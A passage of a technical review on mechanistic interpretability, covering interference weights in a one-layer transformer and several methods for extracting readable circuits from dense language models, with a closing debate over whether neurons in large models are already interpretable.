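The form of the rules accounts for another part. Each rule uses at most eight tokens on either side, and most test only one token. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. The best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, because that token alone doesn't show whether a quote opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use up to eight earlier tokens. A weight that depends on something further back, or on whether a phrase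 refers to a person, would fail even if it had one clear meaning.

A passing rule also shows when a weight matters but not what it does. Reading a circuit requires both, since a weight that matters at quotes might mark them, copy them or suppress a response to them. The test text came from roughly the same distribution as the training text, so the rules might fail on unusual programs. The code model's training text is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a public collection of Python code instead.

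### Weights that are there by accident

Some weights may serve no purpose because they are interference weights, a by-product of overlapping features. In a toy experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two networks on the same task from different random starts and compared the weights between matching features. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which connections are useful, so researchers need another way to distinguish useful weights from interference weights.

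In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026, three Anthropic researchers studied a dense model with one layer, 256 residual channels and 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. The resulting model consists of tokens, positions, features and output logits, most of which a person can interpret.

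Turner, Wu and Batson then calculated the virtual weight for every possible connection. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one part on another through the residual stream, summed over all 256 channels. The connections from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 logits alone number 21 million. Attention and the transcoder bring the total to 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model.

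#### Effective weights and helpful weights

They gave each virtual weight two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities change when one removes the weight, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

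where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives token j. Suppose a source has activation 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.0042. A weight of 5 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000001. The larger weight has a far smaller effect because the rest of the model has already ruled that token out.

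Similarly, when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, the top ones all lead to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

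Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights help. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

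A third feature shows that a correct interpretation can depend on negative weights. It is active at line breaks in blocks of repeated declarations, as in Java code. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The positive direct weights alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. The most effective weights include strongly negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature similar input at these tokens and at line breaks, and the negative weights keep it off everywhere except at line breaks.

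#### Too many useful weights

Among 1,111 sampled weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is real, and much stronger evidence than a large virtual weight.

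Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The 50 million weights left in the last row are about 17 times as many as the original model has. Removing 99% would bring the count close to the original model's, but doing so seriously damaged the predictions. A better score is unlikely to solve this problem. In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so a perfect test that kept every helpful weight would keep nearly half. A more lenient standard would keep fewer, because about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample. That scales up to around 8 million weights, if removing so many at once had no extra effects.

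Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model from its weights, and that the larger problem is the choice of parts. Connections between individual tokens might become much sparser if one first grouped the tokens by language or part of speech. The transcoder could also improve, as several of its features have more than one meaning. *Sparse Transformer* indicates how far such methods fall short even when the right answer is known. A transcoder trained on that model recovered its neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. But the "utions" example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it connects a token directly to a logit.

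Ranking weights by effectiveness or helpfulness also makes the results depend on the dataset, which reading the weights was partly meant to avoid. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises the same objection to an earlier correction, which adjusts virtual weights by how often their two ends are active together. The corrected values depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weights. A connection between two parts that never matter together in the training text scores near zero, but an unusual prompt could still activate it, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. Whether it is safe to ignore such weights therefore depends on whether the aim is to understand the model's normal behaviour or to rule out failures.

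Weight-sparse models don't have to be expanded into hundreds of millions of virtual weights, but they may still have some interference. Two neurons that share a residual channel are connected by a virtual weight, which could be interference if the channel carries two concepts. Turner and colleagues didn't test a weight-sparse model, but measuring helpfulness in one should be much easier. A model with 400,000 nonzero weights needs 400,000 deletions, and the pipeline that writes rules for individual weights already records how each deletion changes the loss.

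## Extracting circuits from ordinary dense models

Gao and colleagues could read their circuits because they had trained the models for that purpose. The models people use are dense, and an equally capable sparse model would take far more compute to train and run. Several groups have therefore tried to extract fine-grained circuits from existing dense models. Their methods differ in what they treat as a node and in how much extra training they need.

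| Method | One node | Extra training | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | A channel of a linked sparse model | A whole sparse model | A four-layer model of Python code |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | A unit between two sparse matrices | Fitting the matrices, plus brief fine-tuning for a whole model | All layers of GPT-2 small, or one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model |
| Parameter decomposition | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | The pieces, plus a network that predicts which ones matter | A four-layer model with 67 million parameters |
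| Native neurons | One MLP neuron | None | Models with 8 and 9 billion parameters |

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense one. They add a bridge, a pair of maps between the two models' residual streams, before every attention and MLP layer. The encoder predicts the sparse model's stream from the dense model's stream at the same point, by multiplying by a matrix and keeping only the largest values. The decoder maps back using only a matrix. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features have to be the channels of a second working model.

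Three extra terms in the training loss align the dense and sparse models. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse streams just before layer i (counting attention and MLP layers separately), and let fᵢ and gᵢ be the encoder and decoder at that point.

- The translation term is the squared difference between fᵢ(dᵢ) and sᵢ, plus that between gᵢ(sᵢ) and dᵢ, each scaled by the size of its target.
- The dense-to-sparse term runs the dense model as far as layer i, encodes its stream, and lets the sparse model finish. It measures the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the dense model's own.
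- The sparse-to-dense term does the same in the other direction.

The hybrid runs matter because later layers can amplify a small translation error enough to change the output. Two four-layer models have eight places to choose between a sparse and a dense layer, so there are 256 possible hybrids. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only those that switch models once.

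After training, they prune the sparse model as usual and pick a node from the circuit by hand. To transfer an edit to the dense model, they take the change in the node's activation between two prompts and multiply it by that node's row of the decoder. Suppose a channel is 2 after a double quote and −2 after a single one, and its decoder row begins 0.5, −0.25, 0. Changing the quote type changes the channel by −4, so the edit adds −2, 1 and 0 to the first three channels of the dense model. At half strength it adds −1, 0.5 and 0. (They also rescale the decoder, because the nodes come after normalisation and the bridges before it.)

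They tried this on two tasks. For closing strings, they chose a residual channel that classifies the quote type just before the sparse model's last attention layer. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered it towards the single-quote value, its probability of a single quote rose steeply. For the other task, they linked a new sparse model to the same dense one and chose a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. On code ending in `return True`, steering towards the value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker than for quotes.

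The experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction with the expected effect in the dense one, but they don't test the edges. The dense model might compute the quote type differently and still respond to the edit, because steering only requires later layers to use that direction. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict a new kind of mistake, as Gao and colleagues did for counting brackets, and look for it in the linked dense model.

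Bridges also don't avoid the compute needed for sparse training. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by training the linked model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Rewriting each matrix as two sparse ones

Yan and colleagues' Sparse Weight Decomposition replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, without using a second model. This creates a new set of units between A and B. Unit i computes a single number from the inputs where column i of A is nonzero, then sends it to the outputs where row i of B is nonzero.

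A 4-by-4 matrix in which every entry is 1 shows how this can save edges. It has 16, but a single unit that adds up the four inputs and sends the total to all four outputs does the same job with 8. Real matrices don't factor so neatly. The method therefore sets a limit on the number of nonzero entries and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h that the researchers record while the model reads ordinary text. Errors in directions that the activations never take cost nothing. The program improves one matrix at a time, refitting it by least squares while the other stays fixed and then keeping only its largest entries.

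Another version needs no text and makes AB as close to W as possible. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, it approximated W better than the version that uses text, with a relative error of 0.37 compared with 0.42. But it raised the model's loss more, because it devoted some of those entries to directions the model rarely uses.

#### Results for one matrix

An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. When the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the method gives 768 units with an average of 1,536 edges each, compared with 3,840 for a densely connected unit. Yan and colleagues fitted the factors with about 16,000 tokens of text, whereas a transcoder of similar accuracy took 2 million.

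They then ranked the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on each task and kept the top ones. On a task that requires an end year later than the start year, a version with 75% sparsity needed 12,303 edges to retain the full score under zero ablation. The narrower of two transcoders needed 184,320 edges, though it reproduced the original matrix slightly more accurately.

Part of this advantage comes from counting edges, as it does in Gao and colleagues' 16-fold comparison. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations with dense factors, which needed many more edges than the sparse version but about as few units on some tasks. When they replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and the transcoder was often competitive.

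#### Results for a whole model

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small is harder because the errors accumulate. Yan and colleagues corrected for these errors by fine-tuning the nonzero values without changing which entries were zero. They compared the result with a model of the same shape that they had trained with sparse weights from the start.

| Model, with 26.8 million nonzero weights | Tokens used | Loss (nats) |
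|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 small | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The factorised model reached the same loss with 0.7% of the tokens. This is a saving for anyone who already has a dense model, but the 0.7% excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2, which the factorised model builds on.

The factorised model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks, but the sparse-trained model's circuits failed the deletion test on two of them, choosing a name and completing Python documentation. This is weak evidence against sparse training. The sparse-trained model was only 2.9 billion tokens through its planned 5 billion, and 31.5% of its weights were still nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The search could also choose only MLP neurons in that model, whereas in the factorised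 model it could choose units inside the attention layers too. The known circuit for the name task consists mainly of attention heads, so a search limited to MLP neurons could easily miss the mechanism.

#### What the units mean

Yan and colleagues inspected six high-scoring units from the year task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text, one to punctuation and one to the names of species. In one attention head, deleting a single query unit shifted most of the attention to the first token.

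But a typical unit in the factorised GPT-2 has about 700 edges, compared with about ten for each part of the string-closing circuit, so tracing connections by hand is still impractical. The factorisation can also produce different units if the text, sparsity level or starting point changes. The fine-tuning rewards predicting text well rather than matching GPT-2, so the repaired model may reach some answers differently from GPT-2. Any circuit found in it needs to be checked against the original model before being used to explain GPT-2.

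### Splitting the weights into parts that survive an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues split a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction and writes that amount along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. The method aims for the model to need only a few subcomponents at each token. The individual weights aren't sparse, because a subcomponent's two directions usually involve every channel.

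The method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), split 24 matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token. In the attention layers, a subcomponent often spans several heads, which suggests that a head is not always the natural unit.

#### How the training works

At each token, a separate network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value between g and 1, runs the model, and penalises any change in its predictions. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on, and the predictions should stay the same. Other terms in the loss lower the importances and discourage subcomponents that matter on many inputs. A leftover piece for each matrix makes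 up the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps this piece small.

Some mask values are random. For others, an adversary uses gradient ascent to find the combination that does the most damage. This makes it harder for the decomposition to rely on deleted parts whose effects cancel out.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an imaginary decomposition to explain why the test must be this strict. It has a separate component for each training text, which exactly reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked as unimportant on all others. This lookup table contains nothing about how the model works, but it passes if the test always deletes every unimportant component together. It fails if unimportant components may stay on, because those made for other texts then interfere. The stricter test also lets explanations combine. If one set of components explains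 one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

The finished decomposition only partly passes. The original model's loss is 2.71 nats. The decomposition's loss is 2.84 with random masks and 2.99 with the importances as masks, a level the original model had reached after 9% of its training. The KL divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original's is 0.83 nats against an adversary that takes 20 steps and 25 nats against one that takes 160.

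#### Pruning for one prediction

Two hundred subcomponents per token are too many to read, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for those that matter to a single prediction. They froze the subcomponents and adjusted only the importances, to keep as few subcomponents as possible while the model still predicted the right token. They ran this search with and without the adversary.

| Prompt | Next token | Full model's probability | Subcomponents, no adversary | Subcomponents, with adversary |
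|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The princess lost` | her | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| `The prince lost` | his | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| `< u , v` | `>` | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

With only the six subcomponents for the princess prompt switched on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, well above the full model's. These subcomponents form two short paths. One uses attention in layer 3 to carry the princess's gender to the next token. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

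But if the adversary controls the remaining subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-subcomponent version. The six subcomponents are still a real part of the computation, since they match the two strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they omit the subcomponents that suppress other predictions.

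When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt using the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". The parts that carry gender in that graph are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. This suggests that the model uses "his" unless something signals a woman.

The bracket case shows most clearly how an ordinary ablation test can mislead. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs at the final token from the full model cuts the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model evidently depends on them. But when the same parts are removed from the 158-part graph and everything outside it is kept off, the probability stays at almost 1. With the adversary active, it falls to 0.021. A researcher who only ran the test with everything outside the graph off would conclude that layer 1 attention is irrelevant.

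Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find small circuits by masking without an adversary, which includes a large fraction of the work on circuits so far. Their results come from three short prompts and a different kind of node, so the 25-fold difference for the princess prompt may not apply to weight-sparse models. Still, the results give a reason to suspect that some very small circuits are that small because the test was lenient.

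#### What the arrows mean

Each arrow in these graphs is an attribution that counts only direct effects on one prompt. It is calculated like the influence scores between neurons in Arora and colleagues' graphs, but is also multiplied by the importance of the source.

A reader can use the weights in Gao and colleagues' diagrams to work out the model's answer by hand. An attribution graph doesn't allow this, because it gives the strength of each influence but not the rule that produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the model's computation. They traced the main paths through the large graphs but left most of the roughly 150 nodes in each unexplained.

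Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output direction so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more on text in general. They chose this example because the model has several subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

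### Using the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They argue that neurons had compared badly with sparse autoencoders partly because earlier studies measured MLP layers in the wrong place.

The last step in an MLP layer multiplies the neurons' activations by an output matrix, the down-projection. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of this step as nodes. If the nodes are neuron activations instead, a circuit can capture a behaviour that depends on a single neuron with one node. The down-projection spreads that neuron's effect over thousands of output channels, each of which also carries the effects of other neurons, so a circuit built from these channels needs many nodes to recover the behaviour.

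In Llama 3.1 8B, measuring before the down-projection instead of after it made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. The task involves choices such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which singles out individual neurons but not output channels.

#### Scoring neurons with RelP

A better scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. It builds a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the current prompt but contains only linear steps. To do this, it freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and part of each neuron's activation function. A neuron's score is then

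(activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × slope of the margin in the linear copy

For example, Llama's activation function multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the ordinary slope there, 1.09, by the input gives 2.18, which overstates the contribution. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88, so the slope is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which matches the output.

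Llama's MLP layers also multiply pairs of values. If the values are 3 and 4, an ordinary gradient method assigns each a credit of 12, their product, for a total of 24. RelP halves the credit to 6 each. With these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated-gradients method in the study needs ten, and RelP did better in almost every setting. Verb-agreement circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect both when the researchers kept only the circuit and when they deleted it.

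#### Few neurons, many edges

The connections are far less compact. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's margin. A diagram of that size is too large for anyone to read, although the count isn't directly comparable with the 9 weights in the string-closing circuit because these edges are measured influences rather than weights.

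Their main case study therefore uses groups of neurons. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "Austin". The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

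One neuron had a similar role across a set of 50 such questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that a single neuron can carry out a recognisable step. The full explanation is incomplete, since it leaves out more than 200 of the neurons the method found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and they say the next step is to find better ways to group and describe them.

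### Are the neurons in large models already readable?

In late 2026, two publications from Goodfire, an interpretability company where most of the core team behind VPD also works, went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models can be understood. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

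Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each run raised the loss by 2.9%.
- Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. To identify functions, the study looked at what drives a neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, as well as at the texts that activate it.
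- Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate it from random texts with 95% accuracy.
- Using the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it.

#### A different account of mixed neurons

Cammarata also rejects superposition as the main reason neurons seem to have several meanings. On this view, a neuron usually grows from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

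The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

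This seriously challenges the idea that networks must pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. It doesn't refute toy experiments such as the one by Elhage and colleagues, where a network stored five features in two dimensions. Those features varied independently, so there was no broader concept to merge them into. Real data contains many related concepts that a network could merge, but probably some unrelated ones too. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

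#### How much the figures support

The percentages depend heavily on how the analyst treats weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other sea voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether it has one function or several depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise.

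Tigges and colleagues defend a focus on strong activations by showing that removing the weak ones does little harm on average, raising the model's loss by 2.9%. But weak activations could still be essential to a particular task, because a small average rise can include a large effect on one behaviour. If the model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats per token, about 400 times the rise that Gao and colleagues measured on ordinary code when they zeroed the query in their string-closing circuit.

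The 95% accuracy also comes from a fairly easy comparison. A description such as "ships and sea voyages" would separate a *Titanic* neuron's texts from random ones even if the neuron did not respond to any other ship. Near misses, such as texts about other ships, would be a harder test. The simulation result is more informative because it measures the effect on the model's predictions, but it covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active.

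Other researchers have been less optimistic about neurons. Seven months before the Qwen measurements appeared, Bushnaq and colleagues gave neurons as an example of parts that don't always correspond to single, interpretable computations. Li and Subramani found that few of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in the circuits for most other examples of the same task. These results can all be true, because a model may contain mostly interpretable neurons and still use hundreds of them to produce one answer, in combinations that change from one example to the next.

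Learned features, the main alternative to neurons, have also given only partial accounts. Anthropic's interpretability team has used them to draw attribution graphs for production models. But Gao and colleagues point out that these graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately. Better nodes may not be enough. Gao and colleagues warn that if capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, that would limit any attempt at a full mechanistic account.
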